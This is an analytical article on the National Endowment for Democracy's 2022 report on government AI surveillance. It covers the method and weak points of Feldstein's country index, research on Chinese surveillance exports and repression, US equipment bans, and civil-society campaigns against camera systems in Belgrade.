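# The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance: the National Endowment for Democracy's 2022 report

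## The 2022 report and its count of AI surveillance worldwide

*The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, by Steven Feldstein, Eduardo Ferreyra and Danilo Krivokapić, is a report on how governments use artificial intelligence to watch their citizens and how democracies might limit the practice. The National Endowment for Democracy (NED) published it in June 2022. NED is a private non-profit foundation in Washington, funded by the US Congress, that has made grants to pro-democracy non-governmental groups abroad since 1983. The report comes from NED's research arm, the International Forum for Democratic Studies, which dates from 1994. NED describes the Forum's job in *International Forum for Democratic Studies* as linking academic research with democratic practice. The Forum publishes the *Journal of Democracy*, hosts fellows and coordinates a network of think tanks.

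Feldstein wrote the lead essay, which surveys the spread of the technology and the attempts to regulate it. He was then a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. The other two essays are short accounts by campaigners. Ferreyra, a lawyer at the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles in Buenos Aires, describes how to research surveillance systems when officials withhold the contracts. Krivokapić directs the SHARE Foundation, a digital rights organisation in Belgrade, and recounts its campaign over Huawei cameras there. Beth Kerley of the Forum edited the volume. She explains in the Spanish edition, *La lucha global ante la vigilancia con IA* (2022), that it grew out of a workshop in November 2021. Feldstein is most interested in countries where checks on the state are weak but campaigners still have room to work, and the two case studies illustrate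 such work.

AI surveillance, in this context, is government monitoring of people with software that recognises, classifies or predicts from images, posts or records. Feldstein, in the lead essay, also titled *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, counts four kinds:

- Facial recognition compares a face in an image or video with stored faces to identify the person.
- A safe city is a package of networked cameras, sensors and a police command centre that a vendor sells to a city.
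- Smart policing covers data-driven tools for police response, investigation, crime prediction and even sentencing.
- Social media monitoring is software that scans millions of online posts for the authorities.

One contract can put a country in more than one category, for instance when a safe city includes facial recognition.

### How Feldstein built the index

The report's headline figure is 97 countries with at least one of these technologies, 52 of them democracies. The figure is based on a dataset that Feldstein began three years earlier. He built the first version with one full-time researcher and some volunteers, as he explains in the Carnegie working paper *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019).

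The count covers 176 countries, taken with two small changes from the country list of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores political systems. For each country, the research team searched public material in English and other languages: news articles, company documents, academic papers, reports by non-governmental organisations and submissions from experts. They sorted this material into three tiers of reliability. The first tier held major international papers and magazines such as the *New York Times* and the *Economist*, and the second held large national outlets. The third held blog posts, web articles and other thinly sourced material, which the team used only after corroborating it several times.

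The report recorded a yes or no for whether each country had AI surveillance, and noted which technologies it had and which companies the sources named. It left several countries, including Hungary, Peru and Belarus, out of the count because the evidence was only circumstantial or anecdotal.

A yes gives very little information about a country's surveillance. Feldstein deliberately did not grade how much surveillance each country does, because he judged that too little is known and that any scoring would introduce the researcher's own bias. He also did not separate lawful from unlawful use or tie entries to any harm. China and France both get a yes. Chinese authorities have combined biometric surveillance with social media monitoring to control the whole population of Xinjiang. The best-known French case in the 2019 paper is Marseille, which joined with the Chinese firm ZTE in 2016 to set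 up an operations centre and nearly a thousand cameras.

Others have read far more into these entries than Feldstein recorded. In *AI technologies*, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 used the 2019 total and wrote that the surveillance was "impacting over 6.9 billion people", or 87% of humanity. That number only makes sense as the combined population of every country marked yes, which includes a country's whole population even if only one city has the cameras.

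### From 75 countries to 97

In 2019 Feldstein found AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries, or 43%. The NED report uses his update, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein 2022), which he released in June 2022, the same week as the report. In the update, he found AI surveillance in 97 of 179 countries, or 54%.

| Technology | Countries in 2019 (of 176) | Countries in 2022 (of 179) |
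| --- | --- | --- |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Safe cities | 56 | 64 |
| Social media monitoring | not a category | 38 |
| At least one of these | 75 | 97 |

Some of the 22-country increase surely reflects three years' growth in AI surveillance. But Feldstein also changed the measure between the two counts, and no one can separate the two effects from the totals alone.

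The largest change is the new category, social media monitoring. Feldstein writes in the NED essay that the 2019 index covered four types of system, but the 2019 paper listed only three, without social media monitoring. A country could therefore enter the 2022 index because of software that would not have counted in 2019. At least 78 of the 97 countries would have qualified under the old categories, since that many have facial recognition. The other 19 may have qualified through smart policing or safe cities, or only through social media monitoring. Under the 2019 categories, the increase since 2019 is therefore between 3 and 22 countries.

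He also changed what the count covers. The 2022 version broadens the scope from AI to "AI and big data" surveillance, but narrows it by excluding private premises such as malls and hospitals. It also excludes automated passport gates at airports, although his 2019 examples of what European democracies were installing included automated border controls.

The update also had three more years of reporting to draw on than the 2019 count, whose sources mostly date from 2017 to 2019. If a reliable newspaper wrote in 2021 about cameras that Peru had installed in 2018, Peru's entry could change from "no" to "yes" even if the country had bought nothing new.

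Feldstein himself inferred a growth rate from mismatched counts in 2019. The 2018 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, an annual survey by the US organisation Freedom House, had identified Chinese AI surveillance technology in 18 of 65 countries. A year later he found it in 47 of the same 65 and wrote that the number had risen. It is hard to believe that 29 countries bought such systems in a year. His team was looking specifically for this technology, so it more likely found systems that the earlier survey had missed.

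### Democracies and autocracies

Of the 97 countries, 52 are democracies, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing how many democracies there are. Feldstein took his regime types from V-Dem, which sorts countries into four groups. An electoral democracy has sufficiently free and fair elections, universal suffrage, and freedom of expression and association. A liberal democracy also has the rule of law, individual rights, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that fall well short of the democratic standard. In a closed autocracy, one person or group rules largely without constraint.

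For 2021, the year Feldstein used, Boese, Alizada and colleagues (2022) counted 34 liberal democracies, 55 electoral democracies, 60 electoral autocracies and 30 closed autocracies in *Democracy Report 2022*. These 89 democracies and 90 autocracies add up to 179 countries, the same number as in the index, so the two sets of figures can be compared. The lower half of the table sets up a second comparison, with the in-between countries that Feldstein calls swing states.

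| Group | Countries | With AI surveillance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democracies | 89 | 52 | 58% |
| Autocracies | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| Swing states | 67 | 44 | 66% |
| All other countries | 112 | 53 | 47% |

The report's count includes 52 of 89 democracies, a rate 8 percentage points higher than that of autocracies, half of which are included. At the autocracies' rate, it would include 44 or 45 democracies, seven or eight fewer. The difference is in the same direction as in 2019, when Feldstein found the technology in 51% of liberal democracies, 41% each of electoral democracies and electoral autocracies, and 37% of closed autocracies.

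Reclassifying a handful of countries could erase the democracies' lead. Boese and colleagues regard 20 countries as too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to place with confidence, and they estimate that there could be anywhere from 80 to 100 autocracies. If ten borderline democracies are really autocracies and all ten have the technology, the shares become 42 of 79 for democracies (53%) and 55 of 100 for autocracies (55%), and the lead disappears. If none of the ten has it, the lead grows to 21 points. The true result probably lies between these two cases.

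A bigger worry is that the method finds more AI surveillance where more information is public. Journalists in Germany or the United States can ask what the police have bought, and they often get an answer. This is mostly not possible in Turkmenistan, one of the countries Feldstein left out in 2019 for lack of firm evidence. He acknowledges that governments and many companies purposely hide what they have. Nobody has measured this bias, but it pushes the figures in the same direction as the result and could easily account for 8 points.

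Feldstein's essay allows for this by saying that slightly more democratic governments than authoritarian ones have "known" AI surveillance capabilities. The executive summary of Feldstein and colleagues' report omits the word "known", which is the most important qualification.

Money also helps explain why countries have AI surveillance, whatever their regime type. In 2019, 40 of the 50 countries with the largest military spending had it. Rich states buy more of most security technology, and many of them are liberal democracies.

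The count still supports a more modest but useful claim, that about half of the world's countries have some documented AI surveillance and that democracies are about as likely as autocracies to be among them. The figure of 52 is evidence against the assumption that the technology is mainly a tool of dictatorships. The figures don't show whether democracies use it as harshly as autocracies do, and Feldstein thinks they generally do not. In the 2019 paper, he names the quality of a country's governance as the most important factor in whether its government uses the technology for repression.

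### The swing states

The NED essay adds a group that cuts across V-Dem's four categories. Feldstein calls 67 partly open countries "swing states", meaning hybrid regimes and weak democracies that could still become more democratic or more authoritarian. He chose them by combining a V-Dem score with his own judgement. According to an endnote, he started with every country between Serbia (0.342) and Jamaica (0.81) on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. He then removed small island states and countries with fewer than 2 million people. Finally, he removed countries with clear authoritarian characteristics or recent turmoil, naming eight: Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, Guinea-Bissau, Haiti, Mali, Myanmar and Somaliland.

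Feldstein gives no reason for the two end points. Serbia, the setting of Krivokapić's essay, is at the lower one, and Argentina, the setting of Ferreyra's, is not on the list. He did not apply the population rule strictly, since he kept Montenegro, which has some 600,000 people. By the regime types in his appendix, the list contains 2 liberal democracies (Israel and Botswana), 36 electoral democracies and 29 electoral autocracies.

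He reports that 44 of the 67 countries (66%) have AI surveillance, but gives no figure for comparison. All 67 appear in V-Dem's ranking of 179 countries, so by subtraction, 53 of the other 112 (47%) have it. This gap is much wider than the one between democracies and autocracies, and it seems to support his view that these 67 countries deserve more attention than they get.

Some of the gap, however, comes from how he drew up the list. The countries he removed for their size or their turmoil went into the other group. They include Barbados, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, which have few cities to equip with the technology, and Haiti and the Central African Republic, whose governments struggle to provide far more basic services. If the eight troubled countries are put back among the swing states, and none of them is assumed to have the technology, the count becomes 44 of 75 swing states (59%)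 against 53 of 104 other countries (51%). The gap then falls from 18 points to 8, the largest drop that moving these eight could produce. Restoring the small countries would narrow it further.

The group of 112 is also an odd comparison because it includes 32 liberal democracies and all 30 closed autocracies, so its 47% is an average across countries as different as Sweden and North Korea. A better test would compare the swing states with liberal democracies of similar size and wealth, and separately with closed autocracies, but Feldstein's published totals do not break down that way. The safest reading is that AI surveillance is at least as common in swing states as elsewhere. That is enough for his argument, which depends more on what weak courts and parliaments allow a government to do with the technology than on how many governments own it.

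### The criticism from IPVM

The most detailed criticism of the index is *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, published in 2019 by IPVM, a trade publication specializing in video surveillance. IPVM checked individual items in the index's source library.

Feldstein's sources included three case studies from the Swedish manufacturer Axis, two from 2009 and one from 2013, about ordinary network cameras it had supplied in China, South Korea and Argentina. For the United States, Feldstein listed Pelco and Infinova as key companies. The evidence for Pelco was a mention of a press release and a dubious market report, and the evidence for Infinova was a conventional camera system on the Los Angeles metro. The sources for Canada included one on the city of Markham's sensors for leaking water pipes and a news story about shopping malls testing facial recognition.

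IPVM also argued that the index missed a great deal. Feldstein counted Huawei as a supplier to at least 50 countries, far more than any other company. IPVM objected that Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker, had made AI a standard part of its range and was selling it in virtually every country. A buyer in the United States could order online the same facial recognition camera that Hikvision had supplied in Xinjiang.

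Both complaints apply to the ranking of companies. Feldstein ranked them by the number of countries in which his sources mentioned them, and IPVM replied that this measures publicity. Huawei and IBM ranked high because they document their city projects, though IBM had shut down its video analytics programme that spring. SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition firm that was then the world's most highly valued AI start-up, was listed for only one country, Mongolia.

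Feldstein answered point by point, and IPVM printed his answers. He removed the mall story and the Axis material. He explained that the Markham item was in the library as an example of a smart city and had never counted as surveillance, and he relabelled it "smart city (non-surveillance)". He largely conceded the difficulty with the companies but kept his position on Hikvision. He said he was documenting government use at scale, so a few cameras in a police department mattered much less to him than a thousand linked to a command centre.

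The first half of that last reply is sound, because a camera on sale in a shop is no evidence that a government uses it. The second half doesn't fit the index well, because the index doesn't measure scale and records both cases as a yes.

IPVM found faulty sources for some countries, but it did not argue that any of those governments had no AI surveillance. Its criticism cast serious doubt on the company data but little on the total of 75 countries, except to suggest that it was too low.

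Several of these objections also apply to the version in the NED report, though the one about malls does not, because the index now formally excludes private premises. The companies column now lists "frequently mentioned companies", which is what it always contained, and it remains a poor guide to market share. The problem of ordinary cameras may have got worse, because "AI and big data" is a broader category than AI, yet the NED report presents all 97 countries as having AI surveillance. The index still omits scale and anything that companies and governments have kept out of public view. Feldstein writes that "at least" 97 countries use the technology, which would be right if the only errors were omissions. Since some inclusions are also doubtful, 97 is better read as an estimate, and probably a low one.

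Beraja, Kao and colleagues later checked the 1,300 or so sources of the 2019 index for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a study of who sells this technology to whom. They confirmed that 313 of the sources, about 24%, recorded an AI trade deal. The other 76% are not mistakes, because Feldstein needed only evidence that a government had the technology, while the economists needed a seller in one country and a buyer in another. For example, a report that an American police force uses an American company's software is valid evidence for Feldstein's index even though it records no cross-border sale.

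No newer country-by-country count seems to have replaced Feldstein's. He last updated the data in March 2022, and the dataset's public page still carried the June 2022 version in February 2026. The nearest recent work is the *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, which the London-based campaign group Privacy International issued in October 2026. The group concludes that governments in both democratic and authoritarian settings are using technology in ways that erode human rights. The report's main findings concern what governments do with surveillance technology, which Feldstein's yes-or-no entries don't show, and they don't include a new total to compare with his 97.

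## Who sells the technology and whether it increases repression

Feldstein argues that Chinese companies lead the market for mass surveillance tools, that state subsidies often help them, and that governments around the world have eagerly bought their cheap products. He writes more briefly about sellers from richer democracies and about the buyers' motives. In 2022 he left open whether these purchases increase repression, because hardly anyone had studied the question rigorously. Two research teams have since tried to answer it, and their findings partly conflict.

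### The figures on Chinese supply

Feldstein first writes that two camera makers, Hikvision and Dahua, have "nearly 40 percent" of the global market. He took the figure from *Mapping China's Digital Silk Road*, an October 2021 web page by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. None of the eight sources listed there looks like a source for market shares, but the figure is plausible. The market researcher IDC put the two companies' share at over a third of a market worth about $35 billion in 2021, according to DW's *China's surveillance tech* (2023). CSIS's figure is a share of the world's cameras and IDC's is apparently a share of the money spent, so CSIS's should be a little higher for companies that sell cheaply.

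Both figures cover cameras in general, including those in shops and homes. Neither shows how much of the equipment in police command centres is Chinese.

The second figure, that over eighty countries use Chinese surveillance technology, comes from a 2020 working paper by the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens 2020) appears to describe the same dataset in more detail. Her team searched company, government and media reports in four languages and found Chinese platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. The data were therefore more than two years old when Feldstein used the figure. CSIS also writes of more than eighty countries, but it lists the same working paper, so its figure is not a separate count.

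Greitens counted a country only if it had a platform that pulls together data for the police, typically a safe city system with a command centre. Buying some Hikvision cameras was not enough. Other think tanks and campaign groups had found Chinese surveillance technology in 18, 43 and 52 countries, while Huawei reported in 2018 that its safe city systems alone served more than 100 countries and regions. Greitens thinks the true number is somewhere in between, since Huawei has a commercial reason to exaggerate.

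Feldstein also reports that 55 of his 67 swing states (82%) belong to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and investment abroad. He marks the members in an appendix but gives no source. He gives no share for the remaining countries, so readers can't tell whether membership is unusually common among swing states. Membership is also weak evidence that a country buys Chinese surveillance technology, because members can buy cameras from other countries, such as Japan.

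Researchers disagree about how much Chinese diplomacy drives sales. Greitens found that countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt its platforms. Carter and Carter found in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) that countries that received more Chinese aid were more likely to receive Huawei projects. But Beraja and colleagues found no link between Chinese aid and imports of Chinese surveillance AI.

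The evidence for subsidies is better. Carter and Carter report that Huawei's telecoms equipment costs up to 30% less than its competitors', partly because of state subsidies and cheap loans from China's Exim Bank. Beraja and colleagues describe how Chinese police forces also support the companies they hire by giving them access to large amounts of data, such as street video, to train their software. Companies that won such contracts became more likely to export.

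### Sellers from democracies and the buyers' own reasons

Feldstein's main example of a mixed market is Saudi Arabia. Huawei had contracts there to build safe cities, and the Japanese company NEC provided facial recognition cameras. The British arms manufacturer BAE had supplied mass surveillance systems, including equipment for intercepting internet traffic. Google and Microsoft ran cloud servers, and Amazon and China's Alibaba were considering a joint role in a large smart city. He draws these examples from his 2021 book, *The Rise of Digital Repression*, and concludes that most governments, especially rich ones, avoid depending on a single supplier.

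The list supports that conclusion, but it overstates the Western role in AI surveillance as Feldstein defines it. Only Huawei's safe cities and NEC's cameras clearly belong to his four categories. Cloud servers can store anything, internet interception is an older technology, and the Amazon and Alibaba project was only a possibility. Western companies have also sold surveillance tools to China itself, and Feldstein notes that some went to an entity in Xinjiang.

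Beraja and colleagues collected data on 1,636 deals in facial recognition and related AI between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. Chinese companies made 250 of these deals (15%) and American companies 215 (13%). In smart city deals, China came first with 158 and Germany second with 124. China is therefore the largest exporter by number of deals, but companies from other countries made most of the deals. The counts include some deals with private buyers, and the researchers know the price of only about one in twenty. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese contracts and $21.5 million for others.

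Buyers have their own reasons for acquiring surveillance technology. Feldstein points to terrorism, insurgencies and large inflows of refugees in India, Pakistan, Iraq and Kenya. He also cites the scholar Akın Ünver, who argues that a country may turn to Chinese suppliers to catch up quickly with a rival that has just done so. Greitens found that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms, and added that local officials with little interest in geopolitics often make the decision.

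In the Philippines, a government that wanted less crime found a Chinese supplier and Chinese financing. During Xi Jinping's state visit in November 2018, the Philippine and Chinese governments agreed on "Safe Philippines", a system of 12,000 cameras that Huawei and a Chinese construction company would build. China's Exim Bank was to lend 94% of the roughly $400 million cost. According to media reports that Greitens cites, IBM already had smart city projects in three other Philippine cities.

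### Cameras without a fall in crime

Feldstein doubts that the technology works as well as its sellers promise. A safe city project gave Lahore, in Pakistan's Punjab province, 8,000 cameras in 2016, but total crime in the province did not fall over the next several years. A smart city in Kenya had barely begun after thirteen years because of legal and logistical problems. People he spoke to in the Philippines called their government's investment in Chinese surveillance technology largely "security theater", which might intimidate people but did little for public safety.

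The Lahore figures can't show how the cameras affected crime. Punjab has over 100 million people, and only about a tenth live in Lahore, so even a large fall in the city might not be visible in the provincial total. Crime might also have risen faster without the cameras, and the police might have recorded more of it because the cameras helped them detect more offences. A better test would compare Lahore with similar Pakistani cities that had no such system in the same years. The figures are still fair evidence against the claim that the cameras caused a large fall in crime across Punjab.

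The other two cases are weaker. The Kenyan project shows that smart cities are hard to build, but not whether surveillance works once it is running. Greitens notes that vendors cite Kenya as a place where their technology has reduced crime. The Philippine remark is an opinion, and possibly an early one. Safe Philippines aimed to cut crime by 15% and improve response times by 25%, but objections from legislators and campaigners delayed its funding. In April 2020, Greitens did not expect it to be fully working until 2022.

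None of this bears directly on repression, because a camera network can fail to reduce burglary and still help the police find the organisers of a protest. Feldstein quotes Greitens, who called rigorous evidence on how Chinese platforms abroad affect crime and repression "thin to nonexistent". The existing evidence was mostly journalism about single countries, such as reporting on how Huawei engineers helped Ugandan security officials intercept the messages of the opposition politician Bobi Wine in 2018.

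### Huawei projects and digital repression

Carter and Carter were the first to test the effect across many countries. They used records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. The records come from AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese finance abroad. The median project was worth $1.2 million, but one credit for Indonesia's state telecoms company was worth $300 million. Communications equipment makes up about 90% of the total value.

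Comparing recipients directly with other countries would be misleading, because recipients tend to be poorer and more populous. Carter and Carter therefore estimated how much repression each recipient would have had without Huawei. For each one, they modeled how repression changed over time in countries of the same regime type, autocracy or democracy, that had no Huawei projects. They then used at least five years of data from before the recipient's first project to estimate how closely it had followed those changes. From this they projected its later level of repression and compared the projection with what actually happened.

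They measured repression with four V-Dem ratings by country experts. The table gives their estimates for projects worth at least $1 million, in points on V-Dem's scales, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means more repression.

| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet filtering | 0.40 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.05) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.43 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.14) |
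| Social media monitoring | 0.40 (0.17) | 0.20 (0.14) |
| Arrests for online political content | 0.21 (0.08) | −0.18 (0.18) |

In autocracies, all four forms of repression increased. Carter and Carter estimate that the increases equal 20% to 25% of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy for the first three outcomes, and about 10% for arrests. Their published numbers for filtering give a slightly lower range, 13% to 22%, since the gap is 2.22 points and the estimates run from 0.28 to 0.48 depending on the minimum project size. This is still a substantial change to be associated with one company's projects.

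In their abstract, Carter and Carter report "no effect" in democracies, but later in the article they more accurately report no clear or consistent effect. Shutdowns and arrests did not increase. Filtering rose slightly, and the rise is statistically significant at the lowest project threshold ($250,000). The estimate for social media monitoring is about half as large as in autocracies, but both estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference. That matters here because social media monitoring is the only one of the four outcomes that is also a category in Feldstein's index.

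Carter and Carter checked several other explanations. Other Chinese aid, arms and finance did not have the same effect, which makes it less likely that the experts simply assume more repression wherever China is active. The general spread of internet and telephone connections did not have the same effect either. Secrecy about contracts probably makes the estimates too low, since some countries in the comparison group may have unrecorded Huawei projects.

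A harder problem is that a government may order equipment because it has already decided to crack down, and would have censored more even with another company's equipment or with none. Matching on earlier years removes differences that were already visible, but it can't remove a change of plan around the time of the purchase. The effects appear after a year or two, which would fit either a slow installation or a gradual crackdown. The study makes it more likely that Huawei's projects contribute to repression in autocracies, but doesn't prove it.

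The study also provides little evidence about cameras. AidData rarely has details of what a project contained, so Carter and Carter could not separate safe-city projects from ordinary telephone networks. They suspect that safe-city projects do more harm than the networks do.

### Imports after unrest

Beraja and colleagues studied a product much closer to Feldstein's subject. They started from the sources of his 2019 index, then searched for further deals by the companies named there and by 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. Their main results also hold with only the deals from his sources. Because it draws on those sources, the study is less independent of the index than it may seem. It also shares a weakness that IPVM found in the index, which is that companies that publicise their contracts are easier to count.

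Their main finding is that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, relative to other advanced technologies such as robotics and genomics. After allowing for national income and distance, these countries usually import less of the other technologies than mature democracies do, but almost as much surveillance AI. In absolute terms, mature democracies made more surveillance AI deals. Among the 100 largest economies, they averaged 18 each, against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies.

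After adjusting for the same factors, China is about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports show no such bias.

The timing of imports suggests that one reason governments buy the technology is to respond to unrest. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rises by one standard deviation, the chance that the country imports Chinese surveillance AI in the same year is 7 to 10 percentage points higher. The researchers found no similar increase in the years before the unrest, in mature democracies, or in imports from the United States. The estimates are barely statistically significant, and yearly data can't show whether the unrest or the order for the technology came first. But the pattern is hard to explain as ordinary crime prevention.

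Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues describe the imports and the decline as "joint outcomes" of a government's move towards tighter control, and do not treat the imports as the cause. A ruler who fears losing power may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Their comparison covers the period from 2005–2007 to about 2020, so some of the decline may have come before the purchases.

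Two of their other results support this caution. Imports of American surveillance AI in years of unrest are associated with a similar decline in elections, though the estimate is less precise. Imports of Chinese weapons also rise with unrest, as one would expect of governments preparing to use force.

The researchers also report that only 1 of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 lighter importers. With so few cases, a difference at least this large would arise by chance almost one time in five.

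### Where the studies disagree

Carter and Carter found that a country's regime type does not predict whether it receives Huawei projects, after accounting for population, income and Chinese aid. Greitens likewise found little correlation between democracy and the adoption of Chinese platforms, but Beraja and colleagues found a clear bias towards autocracies and weak democracies.

The findings most likely differ because the studies looked at different goods. Almost every government wants a cheap mobile network, and mobile networks make up most of Huawei's projects by value. Facial recognition is more useful to a government worried about protesters. Greitens's data fit this explanation less well, since safe cities often include facial recognition, but that study recorded only whether a country had a platform and did not compare it with other imports. Carter and Carter's data also stop in 2017,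 while Beraja and colleagues' data run to 2021 and cover only the 100 largest economies.

The two studies also separate democracies from autocracies differently, which matters most for the swing states. Carter and Carter count a country as a democracy if it scores above 0.42 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index. By the scores in Feldstein's appendix, 51 of the 67 swing states are above that threshold, 13 are below it and 3 are at it. Beraja and colleagues use the Polity index and group weak democracies with autocracies. Neither study reports a separate result for a group like Feldstein's swing states.

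In a supplementary test, Carter and Carter found that democracies with weak courts, media and civil society were more likely to use shutdowns and social media monitoring after receiving Huawei projects. They offer the test only as a lead for future research, and its result is one reason they call their main finding for democracies preliminary. The result fits Feldstein's view that the danger depends on the institutions around the technology. Carter and Carter cite Zambia under President Edward Lungu as an elected government that used Huawei's help against journalists.

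### Restrictions on Huawei and Hikvision

The United States has made it steadily harder for Chinese companies to sell telecoms and video surveillance equipment there. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, banned new models from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese manufacturers. On 26 June 2026 it announced that it would extend the ban to more of their equipment (AsiaOne, *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods*, 2026). The extension covers older Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision products (Mullick, *US expands ban on Chinese telecom equipment imports*, 2026). The wider campaign goes beyond surveillance, and the FCC had also banned new models of Chinese drones in December 2025 (Deng, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover legacy gear*, 2026).

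Since 13 October 2026, the rules have also covered other manufacturers' devices that contain certain components from the banned companies. The FCC first used this power nine days later, against a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). HiSilicon advertises built-in detection of human faces.

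Hikvision has confirmed that it will stop supplying surveillance cameras to the US market, though it may keep some other security business there, according to Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026). DW found tens of thousands of Hikvision devices in use in Germany in 2023, some in police stations.

The FCC's bans are meant to protect Americans from Chinese spying and do not stop either company from selling to Pakistan or Kenya. Wider bans might raise the price of surveillance for poorer governments, since Chinese companies often sell more cheaply. They would be less likely to stop a government determined to buy, because most of the deals Beraja and colleagues found were with suppliers outside China.

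## Campaigns against camera systems in Belgrade and Argentina

The two shorter essays in the NED report describe efforts by people in Serbia and Argentina to limit surveillance in their own countries. In both places, officials refused to say what they had bought, so campaigners spent much of their time finding out. Krivokapić and Ferreyra each took part in the work they describe. Neither account goes beyond early 2022, and later events complicate both.

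### The Belgrade campaign, 2019 to 2021

In early 2019 Serbia's interior minister and police director announced that they would install 1,000 Huawei cameras in Belgrade, in a system that could recognise faces and licence plates. They did not disclose the price, the technical scope, the need for the system or any safeguards, according to Krivokapić's *Starting the Debate on Facial Recognition*. The authorities refused many of SHARE Foundation's freedom of information requests, but the foundation traced the purchase to an unpublished 2009 cooperation agreement between Serbia and China, followed by agreements with Huawei in 2014 and 2017.

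A case study on Huawei's own website also described the project's technical features, including an upgrade to the ministry's command and data centre, and gave the dates of the company's deals with the ministry. SHARE publicised these facts in March 2019. The next day the page disappeared from Huawei's site, though an archived copy survives.

SHARE then asked the public to look for the cameras. Volunteers for the campaign, called #hiljadekamera ("thousands of cameras"), built an online map of verified locations and technical features, which contradicted the short list the police had issued. Campaigners also put stickers with QR codes on camera poles, made short documentaries and sold streetwear. A crowdfunding appeal passed its first target in less than a week. This stunned Krivokapić, because pandemic restrictions had made it hard to tell whether anyone was listening. The donations are good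 evidence that the campaign had committed supporters, but weak evidence of wider public opinion.

Krivokapić leaves out a critique of the interior ministry's assessment of how the cameras would affect human rights. SHARE and two other Serbian groups published the critique on 3 December 2019, according to *Serbia* (2019) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The three groups argued in SHARE Foundation's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade* that the assessment did not meet the legal requirements and that the ministry should suspend the installation. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, one of the three, added that the ministry had cited countries that rely heavily on video surveillance and ignored the growing number that ban or restrict it.

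The ministry did not suspend the installation. But according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Biometrics in Belgrade*, ministry official Slobodan Nedeljković told parliament in May 2021 that facial recognition was not in use, partly because of the data protection authority. This is one of the few signs from the government that legal objections had any effect.

In late summer 2021 SHARE discovered that the ministry was holding a little-noticed public consultation on a new police law, and that the consultation was about to close. The bill would have given the police a legal basis for mass biometric surveillance. Serbia would have become the first European country with permanent, indiscriminate surveillance of citizens in public spaces, according to SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia*. SHARE obtained reactions from members of the European Parliament and human rights organisations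 abroad, and the Serbian media covered the bill extensively. Krivokapić writes that the government withdrew it "in two days".

An endnote in the NED report dates the withdrawal to 23 September 2019, which must be a misprint for 2021. EDRi and SHARE sent their letter objecting to the bill on 17 September 2021, and EDRi's Diego Naranjo still spoke of the bill as pending in a news agency report of 22 September, ANSA's *Serbia:NGO, concerns for law leading to 'total surveillance'* (2021). Krivokapić can't be counting his two days from the letter, which was sent six days before the withdrawal. He is probably counting from the press coverage.

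### Whether Serbia's police have facial recognition

The ministry tried again in December 2022. In Biometric Update's *Serbian rights group warns of implications in biometric surveillance act*, Bojan Elek of the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy described the second bill as a version of the draft from "September last year". Public pressure defeated this bill too by the end of the year, according to Biometric Update's *Serbia's surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*. A newer draft leaves out biometric technology. The police have therefore never obtained the legal basis they sought.

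The authorities obtained the cameras anyway. In an interview in SEE Check's *Facial Recognition Technology Brings Negative Impacts on Civil Liberties and Human Rights*, Krivokapić, citing the police, said there were over a thousand at 600 locations. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2022) reported in November of that year that the ministry had bought 8,000 and deployed thousands of them. More recent accounts also give only "thousands", and nobody seems to have published an exact count.

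It is harder to establish whether the police have software to match the faces. In the same interview, Krivokapić said that the cameras did ordinary video surveillance and that the ministry had acquired no facial recognition software because it was waiting for a law. He was repeating what the ministry had told him and had no obvious way to check it. Global Voices, an international network of writers and activists, reported instead that the cameras came bundled with an AI system for analysing their footage.

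In June 2026 an anonymous source in the ministry contradicted the official position. According to The Geopost's *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* (2026), the source said that the ministry had bought and installed two facial recognition programs, NeoFace Watch from the Japanese company NEC and FindFace from the Russian company NtechLab. The article also reports that the ministry confirmed both programs are operational, but then reports that the ministry did not respond to questions, so the confirmation most likely came from the same source.

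The anonymous official's account is weak evidence by itself, but three older pieces of evidence support it. The ministry's procurement plan for 2019 mentioned an "NEC facial recognition system", though no tender followed. That year, the technology non-profit Qurium found a FindFace server in Serbia. In 2020, a co-founder of NtechLab told *Forbes* that the company had clients there. The ministry therefore probably bought at least one of the programs, possibly before it told SHARE that it had none.

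Neither program comes from Huawei. SHARE's campaign had concentrated on Chinese cameras, while the face-matching software apparently came from Japan and Russia. Such software can work with footage from many makes of camera, so excluding Huawei would not by itself have prevented facial recognition.

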